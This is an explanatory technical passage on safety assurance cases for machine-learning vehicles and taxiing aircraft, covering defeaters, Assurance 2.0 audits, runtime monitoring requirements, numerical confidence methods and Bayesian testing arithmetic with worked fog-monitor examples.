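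Repairs leave another gap, because retraining a network can change its response to every input. In a conventional program, an engineer can often fix a mishandled case by changing a few lines and show which other functions the change could affect. A team that added road workers to SMIRK's training data would have to repeat the tests for children and businesswomen, and might need a new threshold for the monitor. Engineers can instead exclude the troublesome condition from the operating domain until they have repeated the tests. This works for night, which the system can identify from a clock, but not for road workers, who may step into the road anywhere.

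Restriction also lets engineers use conventional methods where they work best. They can prove that a switch responds correctly to an alarm, or measure how far an aircraft travels before it stops. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) likewise includes runtime assurance and contingency management among its strategies for reducing risk, but calls for new AI-specific standards and better ways to handle model uncertainty. Proving that the switch works doesn't help if the alarm never comes, so the case for the vehicle's safety may still depend on its least conventional evidence, which is about what the network and its monitor will both miss.

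## How claims are challenged and how the case is audited

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, although their own tables imply that its monitor made it miss a road worker more often than the limit allowed. Nobody had to hide anything. The averages passed, and a team whose averages pass has little reason to break them down further, unlike someone trying to prove the claim wrong.

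### Why authors tend to find support

Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information to support what one already believes, is a risk in assurance cases because the people who write them usually want the system approved and collect evidence for that purpose. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that such reviewers typically take part only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. By then the developer has built the product, and a serious objection is expensive to act on.

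The bias can also enter through the data. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) retell a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Abraham Wald realised that the engines needed the armour even though they had fewer holes, because aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back to be counted.

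A car's fog log can have the same flaw. If the car opens a record only when its monitor detects fog, the log contains no fog that the monitor missed, so the detection rate calculated from it will be 100%.

The usual remedy is to search for defeaters deliberately and record them in the case. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to hazard analysis, in that engineers should look for ways the argument could be wrong as systematically as they look for ways the system could cause harm.

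### Doubts about claims, evidence and inferences

An assurance case might claim that a car detects fog in time and support this with 1,000 test encounters in which the car had to start braking within 2 seconds of visibility falling below 100 metres. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) classifies defeaters by the part of the argument they attack.

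| Defeater | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Recordings from the road show the car braking 5 seconds late in fog |
| Undermining | The evidence | The clock that timed the tests was wrong |
| Undercutting | The inference | The tests used artificial fog, which may affect the sensors differently from natural fog |

Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook because every statement in the case can be true. The car did pass the tests and the clock was right, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. (Usage varies. Bloomfield and Rushby also call it undercutting when the evidence is merely too weak.)

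In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing cases, a successful defeater makes a claim "unsupported", along with every claim above it that depends on it. The claim may still be true. If an assessor shows that every test took place by day, for example, the car may still detect fog well at night. The case's developers can change the system, change the argument, or refute the defeater with evidence. They can also accept it as a residual doubt if they can show that the risk is small enough. Small doubts add up, so the method also limits their number.

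Eliminative argumentation builds the whole case from defeaters. Engineers begin with the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one could establish a scientific theory by refuting all the reasons it might be false. Engineers have used the approach for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. Its weakness is that refuting every listed reason doesn't rule out a reason that nobody listed. Paul and colleagues face the same difficulty when they argue that a neural network has no unacceptable side effects.

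A team can also abuse defeaters by filling the case with objections that are easy to refute. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that poor records let teams game an audit and project false confidence. From a review of 46 papers, they derive 16 criteria for recording a defeater, including who raised it, why it matters, where it applies, what risk remains after mitigation, and what should prompt engineers to revisit it.

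The criterion about where a defeater applies matters most for fog, because a vague doubt is as hard to test as a vague claim. An evening of tests can settle whether "at night, light reflected from the fog makes the camera overestimate visibility", but "the car might miss fog" is too vague ever to settle. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two case studies and left user studies for future work, so it isn't yet clear whether the extra paperwork leads to better audits.

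### How Assurance 2.0 exposes gaps

Like the templates for Dstl, Assurance 2.0 uses side claims and the same five kinds of step, or "blocks". Each step in Assurance 2.0 should also be deductive, so that if the subclaims and the side claim are true, the claim above them must be true. The table applies the blocks to the fog claim.

| Block | Example | Side claim that needs support |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion (make a claim precise) | "In time" becomes "within 2 seconds of visibility falling below 100 metres" | Braking that begins by then is early enough to prevent a collision |
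| Decomposition (split it up) | Separate claims for day and night | Every moment, including dusk, belongs to one or the other |
| Substitution (replace it with another claim) | A claim about the production car becomes one about the test car | Both have the same sensors, software and brakes |
| Calculation (derive a value) | Total delay is the sum of the sensing, decision and braking delays | There are no other delays |
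| Evidence incorporation (attach evidence) | The test report shows 995 responses on time | The report includes every encounter |

The deductive form shows where the doubts are but doesn't remove them. The claim "The tests represent all the fog that the car will meet" is as uncertain when written as a side claim as it was when left implicit in a diagram's arrow, but now reviewers can challenge it and somebody has to defend it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the premises are plausible rather than certain. They require authors to look for doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that would change the decision.

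In their 2024 paper, which mainly addresses traditional computer systems, Bloomfield and Rushby describe justified confidence as requiring a near-complete understanding of how a system works. Nobody has that understanding of a neural network, so the standard is demanding for a learned controller. It is more realistic for the switch, the brakes and a simple monitor, which is another reason to base the safety argument on them where possible.

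#### Would a bad system have passed too?

Evidence should distinguish a claim from its opposite, the counterclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test result is correct. Engineers had checked the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, those checks don't show how the oracle handles the new ones.

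One way to measure the weight of evidence E for a claim C is

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for evidence that proves little, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose a fog monitor passes 20 tests in thick, even fog. A good monitor would do this with probability 0.98, but a poor one might do it with probability 0.9, because thick fog is hard to miss. The weight of this evidence is therefore only 0.04. If the tests use thin, patchy fog instead, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a weight of 0.8. The harder tests give much stronger evidence, although the developer's monitor is less likely to pass them. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating such numbers exactly, and it is often enough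 to ask whether a bad system would also have passed.

Asking the same question can reveal a badly worded result. "Passed 1,000 tests" is true of almost any system if the engineers keep testing and ignore the failures. The claim should be that the system passed 1,000 tests in a row and failed no others.

A developer can go further and ask a second team to write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. The second team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater, while the first team has to answer them all.

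In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then examine the defeaters and any remaining doubts. They may estimate their confidence as a number only after that, because a high number doesn't make an invalid step in the argument valid.

### Turning doubts into monitoring requirements

Some defeaters arise only after the system enters service. For example, tests that represent today's roads, cameras and software well may no longer do so a year later. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) uses the assurance case to work out what to monitor during operation.

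In their method, engineers go through each element of the argument, including the claims, the evidence and the stated context, and ask what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat it. They write the answer as a challenge, such as "changes have been made to the vehicle since deployment", and identify the counter-evidence that would make the challenge true. For each item of counter-evidence, they then define what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and the trigger that shows the counter-evidence is present.

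Their example is an automated road vehicle whose object detector must meet a safety requirement. The table shows five of the nine items they list.

| Counter-evidence | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection performance in service | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | Rate exceeds the test result by 10% |
| Observed operating context | Camera images from inside the operating domain | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar properties | Images fall outside the test distribution |
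| Camera drift | Drift of the camera images | Rate of drift | Rate exceeds the design assumption |
| Software update | Software version | Change to the detection software | A non-approved version is running |
| Lidar error status | Lidar health | Lidar availability | The detector receives no lidar output |

"Monitor" has a wider meaning here than elsewhere and includes procedures that people carry out, such as checking maintenance records. A car can respond to losing its lidar by itself within a fraction of a second, but counting missed pedestrians across a fleet takes people. The car can't report a pedestrian it never detected, so the count has to come from another sensor, a review of recordings or an accident report.

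A trigger starts an investigation. The engineers find every part of the case that the counter-evidence affects, then either document a rebuttal or act. For example, if one sensor misses too many pedestrians, the rebuttal might be that a different sensor detected all of them, so the vehicle may still be well within tolerable risk. Without a rebuttal, the operator may have to limit the vehicle's speed, keep it out of certain environments or ground the fleet, and state the new limits at the top of the case. These limits also restrict the operating domain, but people impose them on the whole fleet.

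Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recognise that a trigger may turn out to be a false alarm, and this could easily happen under the 10% rule. If the rate in testing was 2 misses per 1,000 miles, a 1,000-mile period with 3 misses exceeds it by 50%. But an unchanged detector would have 3 or more misses in about a third of such periods by chance. The trigger therefore needs to be based on many more miles of data.

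The method improves on engineering judgement alone by giving each monitor a reason that a reviewer can trace. But it only applies to what is in the argument. If the argument omits the assumption that the cameras stay clean, there is no element to challenge, and the method won't produce a requirement to monitor dirt. The example is illustrative, and the researchers plan to have independent engineers try the method.

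### An audit of the fog claim

In this example of an audit, which uses invented figures, the developer claims that the car detects excursions into fog in time. The evidence is 1,000 test encounters at up to 50 km/h. The car began to brake within 2 seconds in 995 of them, and the developer had required at least 990. The assessor lists defeaters and agrees with the developer in advance what would settle each one and what follows if the case fails.

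| Defeater | What would settle it | Verdict if the case fails |
|---|---|---|
| The log includes only fog that the car detected | Readings from roadside visibility sensors, matched to the car's log | Unsupported until the developer recounts all encounters |
| The timing is wrong | A comparison of the car's clock with the roadside clock | Unsupported until the developer corrects every time |
| Engineers discarded failed runs | The sequence of run numbers in the raw data | Unsupported until the developer accounts for each missing run |
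| Night results are worse than the average | Separate results for day and night | Night leaves the operating domain |
| Dirt on a lens hides the fog from the monitor | Tests with a dirty lens | False for dirty lenses; the car needs a separate check |
| The fleet runs newer software | The version on a sample of cars | The evidence covers only the old version |
| Visibility keeps falling while the car reacts | Weather records of how fast fog thickens | True but insufficient; the car must react sooner or drive more slowly |

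Suppose the assessor asks for separate day and night results and learns that there was 1 late response in 900 encounters by day and 4 in 100 by night. The success rate is 99.9% by day but only 96% by night. The overall figure of 99.5% is correct, but it does not show that the failure rate is 36 times as high at night. A hundred encounters is a small sample, but the developer can hardly claim 99% at night on this evidence.

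The assessor then notices that the run numbers go up to 1,012. An engineer explains that the team discarded 12 runs because of "sensor faults". If more than 5 of them were late responses, the success rate over all 1,012 runs falls below 99%. The assessor doesn't have to show that this happened, because the claim is unsupported until the developer produces the recordings. The explanation also raises a new question, since the car is supposed to handle sensor faults in fog.

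The last defeater in the table challenges the step from this claim to the one above it, that the car is safe in fog. The car's stopping distance of about 60 metres is short enough if visibility stays near 100 metres. But in a fog bank with 40 metres of visibility, the car could respond within 2 seconds, as claimed, and still hit a stationary lorry.

After such an audit, the assessor might accept a narrower claim, limited to daylight, clean lenses and the tested software version, once the developer has accounted for the missing runs. Daylight and clean lenses were unstated assumptions in the original claim. They are now explicit limits that the car must monitor, so it needs a way to recognise dusk and a dirty lens.

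### What an independent assessor does

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, assessors review a case without rebuilding it, but they may commission their own analyses and write a separate statement of their judgement. For cases about the most capable general-purpose AI models, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the developer whose explicit goal is to find flaws in its reasoning (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*).

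No assessor can read every record, so assessors have to sample. If a fraction p of the records is wrong and the assessor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding no error is about (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who checks 60 records would miss a fault that affects 5% of records only about 5% of the time, but would miss one that affects 1% of them about 55% of the time. Because random samples often miss rare errors, it is better to look for those by choosing the records where a mistake would matter most, such as all the night encounters and every response that took between 1.8 and 2 seconds.

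Assessors should also trace the data in both directions. They can check whether a figure in the case is right by working back from it to the raw recordings. Working forward from the raw recordings shows whether any data went missing along the way, which is how the assessor in the example found the 12 missing runs.

The assessor also checks that the tested software is the software in use. Bloomfield and Rushby make this a separate subclaim in their example of a sound test process. Comparing digital fingerprints of the program, the network's weights and the settings is safer than comparing version numbers, because someone can change a threshold in a configuration file without changing the version number. For a self-restricting car, the assessor should include the table of limits in the fingerprint, because changing a visibility threshold from 100 to 80 metres changes the car's behaviour without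 changing the network.

Circular support is harder to find. Suppose engineers tune the car's visibility estimate to match a roadside sensor. A year later, a maintenance team recalibrates the sensor using the average estimate from passing cars. Each instrument is now evidence for the other, so both can drift together without disagreeing. Software that finds loops among the claims in a diagram would miss this one, because it runs through two calibration reports that the diagram shows as separate evidence. The assessor has to trace each reference value back to a source that is independent of the car.

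### Can confidence be a number?

A regulator or executive who has to approve a system may reasonably ask how confident the assessors are. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this confidence by assigning a number to each piece of evidence and combining the numbers into one for the top claim.

In a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such techniques. They tried to reproduce each proposal's example, then changed it slightly to see whether the result still made sense. For nine of the 12, they found a case in which it did not. Most of the proposals were supported only by an illustrative example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway argue that one such example can't show that a technique is trustworthy, but one counterexample is enough to cast doubt on it. They conclude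 that the techniques need further validation, through controlled experiments or historical studies, before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

One technique calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the software meets it. If the proof is perfect but the specification is certainly wrong, an equal weighting wrongly gives a middling score, because proving that software meets the wrong specification is no evidence that the computation is correct.

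Bloomfield and Rushby's first reply was that these techniques assess an argument's soundness and its strength at the same time. Assurance 2.0 checks soundness first and calculates a numerical confidence only for arguments that pass. Their 2020 paper already contained two rules for this calculation. One multiplies together the confidence in each subclaim. The other adds up the doubt in each subclaim, where doubt is 1 minus confidence, and is more cautious because it doesn't assume that the subclaims are independent.

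Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on a seven-component fragment of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Each component needed a confidence of 99.3% for the total to reach 95%. A full case is much larger. With 50 components at 99% each, multiplying the confidences gives 61% and adding the doubts gives 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that, under these rules, deleting part of the argument raises the total. Removing one of the seven components increases it from 95.2% to 95.9%. They answer that the remaining argument would no longer be deductive, so the case's authors would have to repair it and reassess their confidence.

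By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that both rules always give very low confidence in the top claim, and that the result hardly depends on the actual argument. Their new method takes into account why a claim has several subclaims. Suppose road tests and tests in a fog chamber each give 90% confidence that the monitor works. Multiplication gives 81%, so adding the second set of tests lowers confidence. If either set would be enough by itself, confidence should be at least 90%, and up to 99% if the two are independent.

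Bloomfield and Rushby show that the new method withstands Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This is progress, but it falls short of what Graydon and Holloway asked for, because a method can avoid every known absurd result and still produce numbers that don't match how often approved systems turn out to be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby stood by their earlier rules for about five years before they stopped recommending them for general use, which is a good reason for caution about the new ones.

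Verbal estimates can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, which contributed to a major failure. They contrast this with the Challenger disaster, before which managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather. Researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about real assurance cases and found that they preferred qualitative methods, such as peer review and defeaters, and had reservations about numerical ones.

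The most defensible use of the numbers is to compare parts of an argument. The *CLARISSA Confidence Measures* slides, which describe software for Assurance 2.0, use the calculated doubt to keep track of an argument's weak and strong parts, but rule out using it for overall decisions. An assessor could use it to decide whether to examine the night tests or the braking tests first. Unlike these numbers, a probability about the system itself, such as the chance of a missed alarm, can be shown to be wrong by tests and service records.

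### Automated checks

Software has long been able to check the structure of a case, for example that every claim has support, but checking its meaning is harder. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) does this by translating the case into a logic program. The person writing the case breaks each statement into an object, a property and an environment, such as "position network", "accurate to 2 metres" and "daylight", and a plug-in then translates the whole case. A reasoning program tries to derive the top claim from the evidence. If it can't, it explains why, for example by listing unresolved defeaters.

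People can add their own rules. A consistency rule might forbid an object from having both "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks". A completeness rule requires every object of one type to share a property. In an assurance case for an open-source drone, such a rule flagged that the security assessment lacked the property "process complete". For the taxiing aircraft, a similar rule could flag a claim about night operation that depends on evidence whose environment is "daylight".

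The program finds only the kinds of gap its rules cover, and it treats the evidence as true. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from authors and evaluators in aviation and the nuclear industry, but they do not report how many flaws the analysis misses or how many of its warnings are mistaken.

Language models can propose objections, or defeaters, that nobody wrote a rule for. *CoDefeater* (2024) tests this in two case studies, and Viger (2025) describes practical experience with it in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*. It is then difficult to sort the useful objections from the rest. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) works with 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial cases, adaptive cruise control and CERN's protection system. People first reviewed the defeaters one by one, and their agreement was measured before the review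 was automated. At ten minutes per defeater, one person would need more than 28 hours to review them all. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) aims to automate the review of whole GSN cases.

Two error rates matter for such tools: the share of real flaws they miss, and the share of their objections that waste the reviewer's time. The first matters more for safety but is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real case. Agreement with human reviewers is a weak substitute, because a tool can agree with them perfectly and still miss the flaws they miss. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls the language-model approaches promising but notes that they have limited coverage and depend on human judgement.

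Barrett and colleagues also use language models to estimate probabilities. Several models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured procedure for collecting expert estimates. Another team can repeat the exercise, which is an advantage over asking a panel of people once. But repeating an estimate doesn't make it accurate, particularly if the models were trained on much the same text.

For now, automated tools are best suited to the early rounds of an audit, when they can find contradictions and suggest doubts with little effort. Auditors still need access to the raw data. In the fog example, a program that read only the assurance case would have found 1,000 encounters and 995 successes, with no sign that 12 runs were missing.

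## Putting numbers on the argument and updating them in service

To quantify the risk of a vehicle that restricts its own operating domain, an engineer has to work out which rates make up that risk, how much testing each rate needs, and how to revise the rates once the vehicle is in use.

### The risk as a sum

A vehicle that restricts its own domain can cause harm while every limit holds, after an excursion that its monitor missed, or during a handover to the fallback. The expected number of harmful events per hour is therefore

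risk = r + (e × m × h) + (a × c)

Here r is the rate of harm inside the restricted domain, e is the number of excursions per hour, m is the share of excursions that the monitor misses, and h is the share of missed excursions that end in harm. An alarm that comes too late for the fallback counts as a miss. The last term multiplies the number of alarms per hour, a, by the chance c that a handover causes harm.

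Suppose a car has 0.01 excursions an hour, its monitor misses 5% of them, and 1% of the misses cause harm. Missed excursions then contribute

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000005

or 5 harmful events per million hours. The car also has 0.1 false alarms an hour, and one handover in 100,000 causes harm. An engineer now makes the monitor more sensitive, which halves the misses but raises the false alarms to 0.5 an hour. The table gives harmful events per million hours, with an assumed rate of 1 inside the domain.

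| Source of risk | Original monitor | More sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Missed excursions | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Handovers | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Total | 7.1 | 8.6 |

The car has become more dangerous even though its monitor misses less. The runway-detection experiment counted rejected correct outputs as lost service, but on a road some such rejections also cause accidents. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) give the example of a car that brakes hard after a false alarm and is hit from behind. They say this happens frequently in road tests of some automated vehicles.

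### Misses that coincide with errors

An engineer can easily get h wrong. Suppose the controller, tested alone, makes a dangerous error in 1% of excursions, and the engineer uses this figure for h. The figure is correct only if the controller errs as often in the excursions the monitor misses as in those it catches.

Suppose that every miss and every dangerous error occurs in dense fog, which accounts for one excursion in ten. In dense fog the monitor misses 50% of excursions and the controller errs in 10%, so the overall averages are still 5% and 1%. Even if the two fail independently within the fog, both fail in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5% of all excursions, whereas multiplying the averages gives 0.05%. The contribution from missed excursions is therefore 50 per million hours, not 5, and it would be 100 if every dangerous error coincided with a miss. The monitor and controller can fail together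 in this way without sharing a lens or a power supply, if the same conditions are difficult for both.

Building the two parts differently reduces the chance that both fail, but by less than it would if their failures were independent. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) summarises experiments in which a pair of diverse programs was, on average, 10 to 100 times less likely to fail than a single program. If each program failed once in 10,000 demands and the failures were independent, the pair would be 10,000 times less likely to fail than a single program.

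An assessor can safely multiply one pair of probabilities for a system in which either of two channels can reach a safe state, as Littlewood and Rushby (2011) describe in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. One channel is complex, and the other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have no faults. If the simple channel is perfect, the system never fails. If it isn't, at worst it fails whenever the complex one does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the complex channel's failure probability times the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. With a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and a 10% chance of imperfection, the bound is 1 in 10,000. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, starts from the same bound. A check that uses a clock to exclude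 night driving might plausibly be perfect, but a camera-based fog monitor certainly isn't, so for the monitor the bound is no lower than the complex channel's failure probability.

Retraining the controller can change the dependence too, because the monitor may catch a different share of the new controller's hazards. Terrosi and colleagues therefore consider it illusory to estimate the new crash rate by multiplying the new hazard rate by the share that got through before retraining. Suppose an early controller causes 100 hazards per million kilometres and the monitor stops 90, leaving 10 crashes. A better controller causes only 40 hazards, but more of them are of kinds the monitor can't handle. The monitor stops 25, leaving 15 crashes over the same distance.

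Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect by simulating a car driven by a single neural network, with a separate monitor that used lidar and could brake. They recorded the controller's crashes and replayed each run with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds. Training the controller further could make the monitor less effective, and could even make the vehicle less safe although the controller had improved. They stopped training early, so the experiment is good evidence that the effect exists but little evidence of how often it would occur in a mature product. Even so, an assurance case shouldn't reuse a monitor's miss rate for a new version of the controller without new tests.

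### How many excursions a test needs

Suppose a developer claims that the monitor misses fewer than 1 excursion in 1,000. The usual statistical test asks how easily a worse monitor could pass. If the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the chance of detecting n independent excursions in a row would be at most

0.999ⁿ

If the true miss rate were 0.1%, the probability of detecting n excursions in a row would be 0.999^n. This falls below 5% at n = 2,995, so about 3,000 excursions without a miss support a claimed miss rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the claimed rate. One miss raises it to about 4,740 excursions, and two misses raise it to about 6,300. Supporting the 5% miss rate in the earlier calculation would take only 59 detections in a row.

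At 0.01 excursions an hour, 3,000 natural excursions take 300,000 hours of driving. A hundred cars each driving 10 hours a day would need 300 days, and somebody would have to find the excursions the cars missed. Testers can collect excursions faster by creating them on a track, but the claim then depends on how well artificial fog and deliberate sensor faults represent real fog and real faults. The excursions also have to be independent, which they would not be if all 3,000 came from 30 foggy nights.

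Claims about the whole vehicle need far more evidence. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) repeats a RAND Corporation calculation that an automated car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show the same rate at 95% confidence.

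### What conservative Bayesian inference adds

The classical test leaves out everything engineers knew before it began. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution. When a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape, which an analyst may have chosen to make the mathematics easy.

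Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a confidence θ that the system meets an engineering goal ε, along with a floor below which the failure rate can't plausibly lie. The method then considers every prior that fits these statements and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. After n trials without a failure, confidence that the rate is below p is at least

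θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Under the worst prior, the system either just meets its goal or is just bad enough to make the claim false, which makes the two cases as hard to tell apart as possible.

The next table applies this to the fog monitor, with a claimed miss rate of 1 in 1,000, a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a required confidence of 95%.

| Confidence before the test that the monitor meets its goal | Excursions needed without a miss |
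|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Classical test, no prior | 2,995 |

Compared with the classical test, strong earlier evidence cuts the testing needed by almost three-quarters, while weak evidence nearly doubles it. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for fatalities, where a car needs 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

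The saving depends entirely on θ, so θ needs its own argument. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating it from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long service. Few learned controllers have that kind of history. A simple braking subsystem may, and Zhao and colleagues expect most of the prior confidence to come from it.

A single failure greatly increases the mileage this method requires. To show a rate of at most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles after one fatality, a Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

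#### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

The type of failure matters as well as the number. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that either allows the controller's proposal or intervenes, so it can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If it has never failed, a log that doesn't distinguish the two types of failure is as good as one that does. After a failure, the distinction can greatly change how much further evidence is needed. In one of their scenarios, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An analysis that ignores the type of failure requires about 10 billion further correct decisions to restore 95% confidence, but one that accounts for it requires about 10 trillion.

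If the assessor has evidence only for a floor on the combined failure rate, no amount of further success restores the confidence lost after an error. A sceptic can argue that a good monitor would practically never make that kind of error, so a single one shows that the monitor is bad. This argument fails if there is evidence that even good monitors sometimes miss dangers and sometimes raise false alarms. Using a coarse log "conservatively" can therefore produce an optimistic answer. The remedy is to calculate the result for every possible mix of failure types and use the lowest.

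To record the type, someone has to judge, usually by simulation, whether each intervention was necessary. Salako and Muhammad assume these judgements are correct.

They also test the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If there is some doubt about it, confidence at first rises as correct decisions accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without errors begins to suggest that conditions have stayed easy. For example, a car that has driven all summer without missing any fog may have met very little, so its record is little evidence of how well it will detect fog in November.

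#### A new version or a wider domain

When engineers update the software or add conditions to the operating domain, they want earlier driving to still count as evidence. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality and now moves to another. The goal is to show that it has the same fatality rate as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the car needs about 19 million fatality-free miles in the new city, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million.

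The last figure, 170 million, is higher than the 69 million that the first city required, because the assessor had 90% confidence in the car's engineering goal for the first city but stated only a comparison for the second. An assessor who can defend a direct prior for the new city should use that as well. The same calculation applies to a new software version, so believing that it is probably no worse than the old one is a surprisingly weak basis for skipping tests.

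### A taxiing example with numbers

Denney and Pai apply ordinary Bayesian updating to the taxiing aircraft in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. They begin with a bow-tie diagram, with causes on the left, a hazard in the middle, consequences on the right, and barriers on the lines between them. The hazard is straying too far from the centreline, and the consequence is running off the side of the runway. One barrier, perception failover, disengages the neural network when its estimates go wrong. Another, emergency braking, acts after the aircraft has strayed.

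Perception failover failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated integrity, the probability that it works when needed, is 24/32 = 0.75. After the aircraft enters service, the operator lets the network stay engaged for longer in order to free the runway sooner. The barrier then fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations by its original definition. Adding the new results to the old ones gives

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 0.714

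Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the centreline markings are obscured, from 5% to 6.7% of operations. This increases the calculated chance of an overrun from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations, a risk ratio of 1.49. If the operator also delays emergency braking, reducing its integrity to about 0.96, the chance rises to about 24 per 100,000, or 15 times the baseline.

If the probabilities multiply along each path in the diagram, the weaker barrier alone would raise the risk on its path by a factor of 1.14, and the obscured markings would raise it by a factor of 1.33. The markings therefore account for more of the first increase than the operator's change does.

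The two updates also use different counts. The barrier update includes 6 successes, which suggests that the markings were obscured in all 10 operations, but the markings update includes only the 4 failures. Using all 10 occasions in both updates would give a risk ratio of about 2.1, and using only the 4 failures in both would give about 1.7. Either way, the risk has grown more than the published figure implies.

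Another drawback of pooling the results is that the 32 flight tests were done before the operator changed the barrier. In service it worked 6 times out of 10, but including the old tests raises the estimated success rate to 0.714. Ten operations alone, however, are too few to show that the change made the barrier worse. A barrier that still failed a quarter of the time would have about a 22% chance of failing at least 4 times in 10 operations.

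#### The baseline against its own target

Denney and Pai set a target of at most 1 overrun per million taxi operations and assume that the baseline meets it, but the baseline rate of 1.6 per 100,000 is 16 times the target.

The scenario covers only a tenth of all operations, so it is allowed 1 overrun in 100,000. The baseline also exceeds this limit, at 1.6 times the allowed rate. The limit is generous, since a million operations would include 100,000 of this kind, and one overrun among them would use up the allowance for all the others. Even if the aircraft never overran the runway in other conditions, the baseline would have 1.6 overruns per million operations from this scenario alone.

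This example shows a weakness in tracking risk as a ratio to its starting level, though the figures are only illustrative and aren't findings about a real aircraft. The ratio was 1 on the first day, when the system was already outside its target. An assurance case needs to compare the current risk with the fixed target as well as with the starting level.

### Safety indicators and practical drift

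A safety indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold and a period of exposure, tied to a claim in the assurance case. For example, "at most 1 overrun in a million taxi operations" is an indicator for the top claim, and Denney and Pai give another for perception failover, at most 2 failures in 10 operations. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy look for defeaters to find quantities to monitor, whereas Denney and Pai also attach indicators to the barriers in the bow tie, which lets them calculate how much a breach adds to the risk.

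Like the 10% trigger in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example, this threshold is based on too little data. Even if the barrier's failure rate stayed at the one in four seen in the flight tests, it would exceed the threshold in about 47% of ten-operation periods.

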